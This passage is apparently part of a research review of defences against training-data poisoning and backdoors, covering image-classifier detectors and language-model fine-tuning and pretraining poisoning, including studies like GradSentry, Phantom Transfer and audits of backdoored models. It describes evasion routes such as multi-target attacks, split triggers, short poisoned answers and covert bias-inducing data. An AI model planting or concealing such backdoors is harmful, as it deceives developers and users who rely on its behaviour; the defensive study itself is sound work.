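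The results for confusion training are harder to explain. It did worst on CIFAR-10, where it had 300 trusted images, compared with 3,000 on CIFAR-100 and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet. But Qi and colleagues caught 92.7% of Adap-Blend's poison on CIFAR-10 with 250. A detection rate of 0% with thousands of false alarms suggests that the method flagged the wrong classes in every run. It also missed an attack that slightly reduces colour detail on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These failures fit *ASSET*'s finding that confusion training is sensitive to its settings and to the poison rate.

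SCR's own results come from fairly heavy poisoning. In every attack in the main comparison, poisoned samples made up at least about 9% of the target class, which corresponds to a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. The share was about 3% in the original Adap-Blend attack. With less poison, the shared shift is harder to estimate, and SCR could miss the class altogether. The comparison also leaves out Adap-Patch.

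### One target class at a time

SCR assumes that the attack has a single target class. If one class in ten has a strong shared shift, the nine clean classes determine the median and the median absolute deviation, and the target stands out. If the attacker instead poisons five of the ten, and the shift strength is about 0.1 in the clean classes and 0.5 in the poisoned ones, the median is 0.3 and the median absolute deviation is 0.2. Each poisoned class then scores 1, far below the threshold of 10, so SCR flags nothing. An all-to-all attack, which makes every class a target, could evade SCR in the same way. With a lower threshold, SCR would examine more clean classes, and it wrongly flags a large share of the images in any class it examines.

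Yang and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and leave attacks with several targets to future work. They put their test of an attack designed against SCR in an appendix and give no result for it in the main paper. An attacker trying to evade SCR might add targets, but might also split the trigger into parts, as in the multi-pixel attacks on SPECTRE, so that the poisoned residuals point in several directions. SCR fits only one shift per class and would probably first find the largest group of poisoned residuals that share a direction.

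## Whether a trigger can be told from a natural feature

Natural subgroups in clean data can cause false alarms. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, argues that without assumptions about the data, no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

In one of two ImageNet examples, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs and kept the correct labels. Models trained on these photographs were then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. The hats worked as a trigger even though a cat in a hat is a plausible picture.

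The other example used an unmodified training set. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to another photograph was enough to make a model classify the photograph as "tennis ball". Earlier work had found that deer antlers have the same effect in CIFAR-10. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to search existing datasets for objects that appear together by chance. An attacker can relabel those photographs to get poisoned samples with a real object as the trigger, without editing any images.

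The tennis ball is a real weakness in the model, but the dataset contains no poisoned samples, so any flag would be a false alarm. The hat photographs are poisoned only because an attacker made them, which is a fact about their history, not their content. The argument is weaker for dirty-label attacks, since a reviewer can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is wrong. But the reviewer is still assuming something about clean data, namely what road signs look like.

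### Detection without assumptions

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related result. Their detector receives a training set of N samples and must decide whether an attacker has poisoned it. It also knows the exact distribution of clean data, which no real defender does. Suppose its error rate must stay below α for every possible pair of clean and poisoned distributions that overlap by at most a fraction β. For large sample spaces, N must then be at least about

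√(β |X| ln(1/2α)),

where |X| is the number of possible samples. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so |X| is 256 to the power of 3,072. With an overlap of 0.1% and an error rate of 10%, the detector would need at least 10^3697 images. A larger trusted sample would not help, because this detector already knows everything such a sample could reveal.

They also show how an attacker can exploit a known detector. Their example detector projects every data point onto one fixed direction and compares the result with clean data. The attacker shifts the poisoned points so that their projections match the clean distribution. With 150 points and 50% of the whole set poisoned, the test found no significant difference (p = 0.24), although the poison had moved the classifier's decision boundary.

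The theorem rules out a single detector that works for all data and all attacks, but detection may still be possible in a narrow domain such as photographs of birds, which make up a tiny part of the 256^3072 possible images. If clean and poisoned samples never overlap, the lower bound disappears. If the defender also knows the attacker's distribution, the problem becomes an ordinary statistical test between two known alternatives. The good results in earlier sections are therefore compatible with the theorem, but each depends on an assumption that a developer would have to state and an auditor would have to judge. Pichler and colleagues add that the results published for almost all defences cover only backdoored models, so their false-positive rates on clean models are unknown.

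The theorems in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) concern a different attacker, who builds the model and can hide a backdoor in it without touching the training data.

An attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot hide the trigger rule in the same way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. But the defender first needs examples known to carry the trigger, so the result does not help find poisoned samples in a dataset.

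### Four assumptions and how they fail

Khaddaj and colleagues group existing defences by what they assume:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in the representations | Adaptive attacks blur the two groups |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | A hat is large but looks natural |
| Poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Clean-label samples can improve it |
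| Useful natural features occur in more samples than the attacker can poison | Many useful features occur in only a few samples |

The last assumption underlies defences that come with a proof. One of them divides the training set into parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions. A poisoned sample can affect only one vote, so a fixed number of poisoned samples cannot overturn a large enough majority. Accuracy falls, however, because each model trains on few examples of anything rare. Lin and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and nine altered labels. It gave a correct and provably safe answer for 56.2% of test images, but for only 14.8% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

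### The strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a sticker", and its support as the set of training images that have the property. They measure a feature's effect using the margin, which is the model's score for an image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. A positive margin means the model predicts the given label.

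The output function g(k) is the average margin on images with the feature, for models trained on random subsets that contain exactly k other images with it. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example helps. In an invented case, a training set contains four stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". One of them serves as the test image, so k runs from 0 to 3. For comparison, the table includes four ordinary speed-limit signs photographed under a grey sky.

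| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(k), sticker | −6 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| s(k), sticker | 3 | 4 | 2 | |
| g(k), grey sky | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| s(k), grey sky | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | |

The model gives the test sign its true label, "stop sign", when there are no other stickered signs in training, but two are enough for it to learn the backdoor. The grey sky hardly matters, because the model recognises signs under grey skies anyway.

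To illustrate the idea on real data, the researchers put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 training images, gave them all the same target label and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset. The margins of poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the subset, while those of clean images stayed flat.

The assumption is plausible, but it may not hold where the detector measures strength. A working backdoor must raise g from a low value to a high one, so its strength must be large for some k. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one instead. However, the detector measures strength at only one value of k. If the poisoned set has p images and each model trains on half the data, that value is p/2, and the backdoor's strength need not be large there.

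### Searching for the strongest feature

The defender does not know which feature to measure, so the method searches for it:

1. Train 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset and record every image's margin under each model.
2. For each image, fit a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts its margin from which images were in the training subset. The formula has one weight for every training image.
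3. Search for groups of images that strongly raise one another's margins.
4. Score each image by how often it appears in these groups, remove the top 10% and retrain.

Step 3 works because the strength of any feature can be calculated from the weights. The calculation takes the average weight that images in the support have on one another and subtracts the average weight that all other images have on them. If stickered stop signs raise each other's margins by 0.5 on average and other images raise them by 0.001, the sticker has a strength of about 0.499.

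The researchers prove that the poisoned set is the best possible group of its size if the backdoor is stronger than every other feature of equal support by more than

2pC √ε n^(1/4).

Here n is the number of training images, ε is the datamodels' mean squared error and C is a constant. With 750 poisoned images among 50,000, the required gap is about 22,400 times C√ε. The actual gap is likely to be small, because the definition counts any set of images as a feature, including the poisoned set with one image swapped for a clean one, which is almost as strong as the backdoor. The guarantee is therefore unlikely to cover a real dataset unless the defender restricts which features count.

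Finding the best group is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and the defender does not know p. Even a simplified version took a commercial solver several days. The published detector instead uses an approximation, which the guarantee does not cover. It starts with a random group and repeatedly makes the swap that improves the group most, until no swap helps. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes between 10 and 5,120.

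### Results on eight attacks

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates after removal and retraining. The strongest competing method, inverse self-paced learning, assumes that poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Attack and poison rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Feature strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
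| Dirty-label, first trigger, 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label, first trigger, 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger, 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger, 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, distorted images, 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, distorted images, 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
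| Clean-label, undistorted images, 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, undistorted images, 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

(The dirty-label rates appear to be shares of the whole training set. The clean-label rates are probably shares of the target class, because 10% of the whole set would have covered every image in that class.)

The new detector clearly beat inverse self-paced learning only on the last two attacks. Removing so many images lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. With SPECTRE, attacks still succeeded 8% to 88% of the time in the six tests that included it. This is much worse than in the tests by Hayase and colleagues, so the comparison may depend heavily on the network and settings.

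The second row of the table required a correction. With 5% of the data poisoned, half the dataset contained enough poison to teach the model the backdoor fully. More poison made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Even when the researchers used the true list of poisoned images to compute the backdoor's strength at each image, a poisoned image outranked a clean one only 60.9% of the time, where 50% is chance. With subsets of 30% instead of half, this rose to 99.3%. The researchers found the problem by plotting the strength of a backdoor they had planted themselves. A defender couldn't make this plot and would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one worked. An attacker could exploit this by adding more poison.

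They also removed 20% of the images for that attack, instead of 10%. Like spectral signatures, the detector removes a preset quota, even from clean data. The eight attacks do not include Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch or any attack aimed at feature strength.

### The price of 100,000 models

Each experiment required training a separate set of 100,000 models. Each model took about 40 seconds to train, so the full set took roughly a day on 16 GPUs, each training three models at a time. This used about 380 GPU-hours for a dataset of 50,000 small images, compared with 2.5 hours for confusion training. Repeating this for a large modern model would be infeasible.

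Influence functions save computation by approximating how removing training images would affect a model without retraining it. However, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) found that they often underestimate this effect when a model has at least about as many parameters as training samples. Rubinstein and Hopkins constructed simple poisoning attacks that would fool a detector based on influence functions, and proposed a correction that would catch these attacks with little extra computation.

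*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval of poisoned training images when 1% of the whole training set is poisoned. But the search starts from a test image that carries the trigger, so it could help an investigator after an attack is discovered, but not a developer screening a new dataset.

### RPP: adding noise to each image

Randomized probability perturbation (RPP), a February 2026 method by Lin and colleagues, also relies on triggers being strong, but it tests each image separately. The defender trains a single model on the suspect data, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's class probabilities change. A trigger should keep working under noise, so the probabilities should change less for poisoned images than for clean ones.

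The score is the average, over several noisy copies of an image, of the largest change in any class probability. Suppose a model gives a stickered stop sign a 0.98 probability of being a speed-limit sign, and gives three noisy copies 0.95, 0.97 and 0.93. The changes are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05, so the score is 0.03. If the probability for a real speed-limit sign drops from 0.98 to 0.60, 0.75 and 0.45 in its noisy copies, its score is 0.38.

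RPP flags images with low scores. It sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest score in a trusted sample, usually of 100 images. On balanced CIFAR-10, training took under ten minutes on one GPU, and scoring all 50,000 images at the reported speed would take about another 14 minutes.

### What RPP certifies

Lin and colleagues call RPP certified because they state two guarantees, one of which limits the false-positive rate. If a clean image comes from the same distribution as the 100 trusted ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of their scores, so the chance that it lands at or below the sixth-lowest is about 6%. On held-out clean CIFAR-10 images, the false-positive rate was 4.0% to 5.5%.

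In the detection experiments, however, the false-positive rate reached 31.2%. A likely reason is that the model was trained on the images being inspected but not on the trusted ones. It may have memorised some clean training images, which would make its predictions for them unusually stable and their scores unusually low. The mix of classes also matters. When the trusted images had the same class proportions as the training set, the highest false-positive rate for the patch attack was 13.7%.

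The other guarantee concerns detection. It states that RPP will catch a poisoned image if the size of the trigger, ‖δ‖, satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ σ [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

The trigger's size is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and σ is the noise level. The model gives the triggered image a probability p of belonging to the target class, and q is an upper limit on that probability for a noisy copy without the trigger. ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score, here set to the detection threshold. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.09 and q = 0.05, the trigger's size must be at least 2.93.

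The theorem also assumes that noise lowers the target-class probability of a triggered image, which held for at least 99.6% of the poisoned images tested. But the published proof does not establish the guarantee. It starts from a poisoned image whose score is at most ζ and derives that the trigger must meet the theorem's size condition. This shows that RPP misses smaller triggers, but not that it catches larger ones. A large trigger that stops working under noise could meet the condition and still get a high score. A defender also could not check the condition, because it depends on the unknown trigger and on the image before the attack. The evidence for RPP is therefore experimental.

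### When one class dominates

Most detector studies use classes of equal size, whereas real datasets often have a few common classes and many rare ones. Lin and colleagues found that this imbalance helps the attacker. They relabelled images from rare classes as the most common class, which the model already tends to favour. On handwritten digits with 0.3% of the training set poisoned, a trigger of size 4 worked 39.2% of the time when the classes were equal in size and every time when the largest class was 100 times the size of the others.

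Class imbalance also weakens the detectors. The next table gives detection and false-positive rates for the patch attack on CIFAR-10, where one class is larger than the other nine by the ratio shown.

| Detector | Equal classes | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 35.2% / 7.3% | 29.7% / 5.3% | 0.1% / 0% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 50.8% / 3.8% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
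| Confusion training | 93.9% / 8.7% | 68.9% / 0.2% | 0% / 14.0% | 0% / 3.2% |
| ASSET | 89.9% / 17.8% | 60.0% / 6.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 3.3% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 96.7% / 3.2% | 100% / 9.2% | 83.3% / 14.3% |

Part of the decline occurs because poisoned images make up a smaller share of the target class when the dataset is imbalanced. If 0.3% of balanced CIFAR-10 is poisoned, the 150 poisoned images are about 3% of the target class. At 200 to 1, the common class, which is the target, has 5,000 images and the other nine have 25 each. The same poison rate gives 16 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the target class, too few for methods that look for a group within it. RPP avoids this problem by scoring each image separately.

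Its advantage is smaller for other attacks. Across ten attacks at 200 to 1, its detection rate ranged from 41.5% to 83.3%. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a wildlife photograph collection with naturally uneven class sizes, it detected 74.8% to 87.1% of the poisoned samples across six attacks, with false-positive rates between 10.9% and 24.3%.

The results for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch call for caution. With equal classes, RPP caught 89.0% and 92.2% of their poison, but activation clustering caught almost as much, at 88.0% and 91.7%. Qi and colleagues had found that activation clustering caught none. Lin and colleagues required every attack to succeed more than 90% of the time, which may have made the disguise weaker than in the original attacks.

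They also tested two ways to evade RPP itself. The first used fainter triggers and compensated by poisoning 10% of the whole training set. RPP detected 99.7% of these samples when the classes were of equal size, but only 46.5% at a class imbalance of 200 to 1. The second added noise to the trigger in a fifth of the altered images and kept those images' original labels. This lowered the detection rate to 90.0% with equal classes and 59.7% at 200 to 1.

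Even without an adaptive attacker, an auditor would find the flags hard to use. At the rates in the table, a dataset with 16 poisoned images and 200 clean images for each poisoned one would produce about 13 correct flags and 745 false alarms, or one correct flag in 57.

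## Detectors on language-model fine-tuning data

Most of the detectors described so far begin by sorting the training samples by label. Developers fine-tune a language model for a particular job by training it further on prompts paired with the answers it should give. These examples usually have no labels to sort by, and some may come from untrusted sources.

### No classes and no wrong labels

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with "The answer is Lima", even if the user suggests Quito. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before some training prompts and changes their answers to agree with whatever the user suggested. The finished model still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, but accepts almost any wrong suggestion that follows the phrase.

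The planted behaviour is agreeing with the user, which can appear in answers about any subject, so the poisoned samples don't share a label. Some of them are correct, because users sometimes suggest the right answer. A fine-tuning set can also mix arithmetic, recipes and computer code, and without classes to separate them, the ordinary differences between these samples can hide a small poisoned group.

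The trigger can be just as hard to identify. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built some backdoored models that disparage one famous person. The trigger is that the prompt concerns this person, so the poisoned samples contain no added word or phrase and read like ordinary hostile opinion.

Simple text filters can fail because poisoned examples are not always unusual in the ways the filters measure. One common filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability (high perplexity), and another flags answers that the fine-tuned model still fits badly (high loss). *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested both on poisoned data for three tasks, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%, and both caught little of the poison. The poisoned inputs had lower perplexity than clean ones, and the poisoned answers had lower loss.

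The loss filter ranked a random poisoned sample above a random clean one 2.9% of the time on one task and 0% on the other two. Poisoned samples nearly always had lower loss than clean ones, so removing the samples with the lowest loss would have caught nearly all the poison. In the image experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, the poisoned samples had high loss, but that classifier had been trained only on clean images, while this language model had already made two passes through the poisoned data. A defender who uses loss as a signal has to know whether the model has already been trained on the poisoned data.

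### The spectrum of a single gradient

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) scores every sample separately, so it doesn't need classes. The score comes from the sample's gradient, which describes how each of the model's weights would have to change to make the given answer more likely. The gradient is computed only for the model's last layer, which converts the internal representation into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. This layer's gradient is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and one column per number in the representation.

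Before fine-tuning begins, the defender takes these steps for each sample:

1. Compute the gradient matrix and keep the first eighth of its rows and columns, to save time.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in different directions.
3. Divide each singular value by the sum of all 16, which gives shares p₁ to p₁₆.
4. Compute the normalised entropy, H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.
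5. Flag the sample if H exceeds a threshold.

H is 0 when a single direction carries the whole gradient and 1 when all 16 directions carry equal amounts. In a hypothetical example with four singular values instead of 16, a clean sample with values of 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has shares of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, so H is 0.31. A poisoned sample with values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so H is 0.92.

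Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to score higher than clean ones. They reason that a clean sample mostly reinforces what the model already knows, which takes changes in only a few directions. A poisoned sample must also teach the model to link the trigger to the attacker's response, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

To set the threshold, Zhao and colleagues draw a smooth curve through the distribution of scores and look for two peaks, one towards 0 and one towards 1. The threshold is the lowest point between them. If there is no clear second peak, as one would hope with clean data, the method uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

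### What GradSentry catches

The main tests used the language model Llama-2-7B and four sets of factual questions with 3,401 to 5,000 training samples each. The four triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words inserted in several parts of the prompt, and a prompt rewritten in biblical style. Each backdoor added an invitation to click on a malicious link. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training set.

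GradSentry caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and none of the backdoors worked in models fine-tuned after those samples were removed. The false-positive rates in the table are derived from the published F1 scores. The last two columns give the share of samples that GradSentry and GraCeFul, an earlier gradient-clustering method, flagged in unpoisoned data.

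| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | GradSentry, false-positive rate | GradSentry, unpoisoned data | GraCeFul, unpoisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 49.8% to 99.0% | 8.0% to 9.6% | 10.6% | 47.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 94.0% to 99.5% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| CoQA | 95.0% to 99.0% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.4% |
| NQ | 95.9% to 99.1% | 0.5% to 0.6% | 0.6% | 8.3% |

On three of the four datasets, GradSentry flags almost no samples when the data contains no poison, which is true of few of the image detectors. On the fourth, WebQA, it flags about a tenth of the clean samples whether or not the dataset is poisoned.

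Neither the type of trigger nor the poison rate made much difference to GradSentry. Zhao and colleagues varied the rate from 1% to 90% of the training set and averaged the results over all datasets and triggers. GradSentry caught all the poisoned samples at every rate. Its F1 score averaged 82.4% at rates up to 5% and 98.8% at rates above 50%, where GraCeFul and another clustering method scored 50% or less. GradSentry's score was lower at low rates because false alarms lower precision more when there is less poison. On WebQA, a rate of 1% means about 34 poisoned samples, and a false-positive rate of 9% would add some 300 false alarms.

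GradSentry's settings matter more than these results suggest. When Zhao and colleagues took gradients from some middle layers, the automatic threshold flagged almost the whole dataset. In tests of six other language models, the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80, so the fallback of 0.7 can be too low. A developer's record of a GradSentry run would have to state the model, the layer and how the method set its threshold.

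There is also a simpler explanation for some of the success, which is the length of the answers. For one sample, the gradient of the last layer is

G = Σₜ (qₜ − yₜ) hₜᵀ,

with one term for each token t that counts towards the loss. Here qₜ contains the model's predicted probabilities, yₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and hₜ is the representation at that point. Each term acts in only one direction. If only the answer counts towards the loss, as is usual in fine-tuning, an answer of m tokens has at most m non-zero singular values, and H cannot exceed log m / log 16. For six tokens that limit is 0.65, below the fallback threshold whatever the answer contains.

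Answers to factual questions are often just a name or a date, and the invitation to click on a link makes them much longer. The poisoned samples might therefore score higher partly because their answers are longer. Zhao and colleagues did not compare them with clean samples whose answers were the same length. The limit also suggests a weakness, because a poisoned sample with a one-word answer has too few answer tokens to reach a score of 0.7. In some of the models built by Hughes and colleagues, for example, the backdoor changes a one-word verdict on a harmful message from "unsafe" to "safe".

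Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows how it works. This attacker adds two harmless sentences to each prompt and keeps half or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious link. GradSentry still caught every poisoned sample. But neither change removes or shortens the malicious text, so a score that responds to that text would hardly fall. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could instead choose the poisoned text to minimise the score directly, and they claim robustness only against the attack they tested.

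### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned answers that contain no link, odd phrase or visible opinion. They read as short, ordinary replies to everyday requests, such as explaining what an API is, but fine-tuning on them makes a model strongly favor a target the attacker chose. The main experiments used four arbitrary targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom.

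The main version of the attack has no trigger, so it is data poisoning but not a backdoor. Its success rate is how often the model answers with the target when asked 50 questions, such as one asking it to name a favourite country. The rate averaged 51% over 32 training runs with four language models, compared with 0.25% for models trained on comparable clean answers.

Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences that act on the data, including a control that removed 10% of the samples at random. None stopped the attack consistently. The table gives attack success rates for one model, GPT-4.1 Mini. In the table, isolation forest is a general method for finding outliers, the judge is a language model that had a full description of the attack and its target, and paraphrasing means another language model rewrote every answer.

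| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 63% |
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 60% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 58% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 57% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 50% |
| Informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 50% |
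| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 33% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | 32% |

Each figure for a single target comes from one training run and 50 questions, so sampling error alone is about ±14 percentage points. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE did no better than random removal within that margin. Activation clustering may have helped a little. Paraphrasing clearly helped, but the attack still succeeded far more often than the 0.25% rate seen with clean data.

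The judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned samples, although a version given less information flagged every poisoned sample in an established backdoor attack that inserts the word "BadMagick". A simple count of unusual words also flagged every poisoned sample in that attack.

### No clean majority to compare with

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering and isolation forest all look for a minority of samples that differs from the rest, but these datasets had no such minority because every sample was poisoned. Removing the most unusual 15% of such a dataset leaves the other 85% still entirely poisoned. SPECTRE had already failed for a similar reason on CIFAR-100, where half of the target class was poisoned.

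Filtering a wholly poisoned dataset can help only if it removes the samples that contribute most to the effect. Draganov and colleagues' classifier, trained to sort samples into clean data and the four kinds of poison, seems to have done this for the Stalin samples, which it recognised best. After it removed the samples it classified as poisoned, the 9,346 that remained were all poisoned too, but the model trained on them never named Stalin. A real defender could not build this classifier, since training it requires examples of the poison and advance knowledge of the targets.

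Draganov and colleagues also put the older detectors at a disadvantage by running them on the output of a general sentence encoder instead of the activations of the model they were fine-tuning. A sentence encoder is a network that summarises the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Theirs was not trained on the poisoned data, whereas the spectral signatures method relies on that training to make the poison stand out. Because the encoder summarises meaning, it is also unlikely to capture a pattern that an informed judge cannot find by reading.

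The results therefore don't show that these detectors would fail on the activations of a model trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned answers. The failures of the judge and paraphrasing are stronger evidence, because neither defence needs most of the data to be clean. Draganov and colleagues also tested both defences on a version with a real backdoor, in which mentions of Reagan make the model favour Catholicism. Half of the 50,000 training samples were clean. The backdoor survived both defences, but the published results for this dataset don't include the outlier detectors.

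GradSentry has not been tested against Phantom Transfer either. Its tests so far used answers that contained a malicious link, and Phantom Transfer adds nothing comparable to the answer. Draganov and colleagues do not know which features of the text carry the effect, but they suspect subtle patterns of wording that models associate with the target. They also did not formally test whether human reviewers could detect the poison.

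### Questioning the trained model

A developer can also look for the poison's effect in the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on the models that favoured Reagan. One was Petri, an automated tool that uses one language model to interrogate the suspect model and another to rate the conversation. With its standard instructions, Petri rated the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and an unpoisoned model 6.4.

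Asking the models direct questions, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", worked better. A judge model assessed the answers and flagged a problem in every evaluation of the four poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of the unpoisoned one. But it mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of its explanations for any model, so an auditor would usually learn that something was wrong without learning what.

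The version with a trigger was harder to find. Direct questions raised suspicion in 0% to 20% of evaluations for three of the four models and in 80% for the fourth, Gemma-3, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. The unpoisoned model was also a Gemma-3, so only the Gemma-3 result is a like-for-like comparison. It suggests that the audit detected a change, but none of the explanations mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

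Hughes and colleagues tested whether an auditor with access to a model's weights, but not its training data, could recover the trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models, with 1% to 10% of the training data poisoned. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger and instead produced strings that made the model misbehave in general. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens, to which the researchers had added the true trigger, and ranked them by how often each activated the harmful behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but a real auditor would include the trigger in the list only by luck. The method also does not help when the trigger is a topic rather than a token.

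No method found every backdoor, but the searches provided some indirect evidence, because many backdoored models had also become unusually easy to manipulate with other prompts. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this as a sign of possible tampering.

### When the number of poisoned samples matters

Souly and colleagues inserted the 250 documents during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes and with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

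Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor that makes a model call a hidden tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Backdoors that reliable became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The required number therefore varies with the attack and the training procedure, but in both studies adding clean data did not protect the model.

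Phantom Transfer's effectiveness, by contrast, depended on the share of poisoned samples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reply in German when the user's name is Michael. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the attack worked 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned and never when all of them were. Without clean data, even 20 times as many poisoned examples produced German replies at most 4.0% of the time.

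| Study | Planted behaviour | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish or harmful answers after a trigger | Number of poisoned samples |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call after a trigger | Number of poisoned samples |
| Draganov and colleagues | General liking for a target, no trigger | Share of poisoned samples |
| *Homeopathic Learning* | German replies to one name | Share, with a peak at 30% |

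The difference may depend on whether clean samples contradict the poison. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger phrase, so training on it does little to weaken the response to that phrase. A general bias in favour of Reagan has no trigger, so every clean answer trains the model back towards its normal behaviour. In the German example, the clean samples may help the model learn that the name is the trigger.

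The right response to poison therefore depends on the kind of attack. Mixing in trusted data weakens Phantom Transfer, though Draganov and colleagues note that the defender needs enough trusted data to do this. Adding trusted data does little against a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their proportion. In a heavily poisoned dataset, adding trusted data or filtering out only part of the poison could even strengthen a backdoor like the one in *Homeopathic Learning*.

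### One document in 36 million

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, out of some 260 billion in the largest model's training data. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000028% of the text, or about one document in 36 million if the other documents had the same average length. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale.

At such low poisoning rates, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, as in the earlier calculation. A detector must also catch enough of the poison to prevent the backdoor. If 100 remaining poisoned documents are too few to implant the backdoor, as in the experiments, a filter has to catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents. But an attacker can publish more. The filter would have to catch 96% of 2,500 documents or 99.6% of 25,000, and even 25,000 would make up less than 0.0003% of the corpus.

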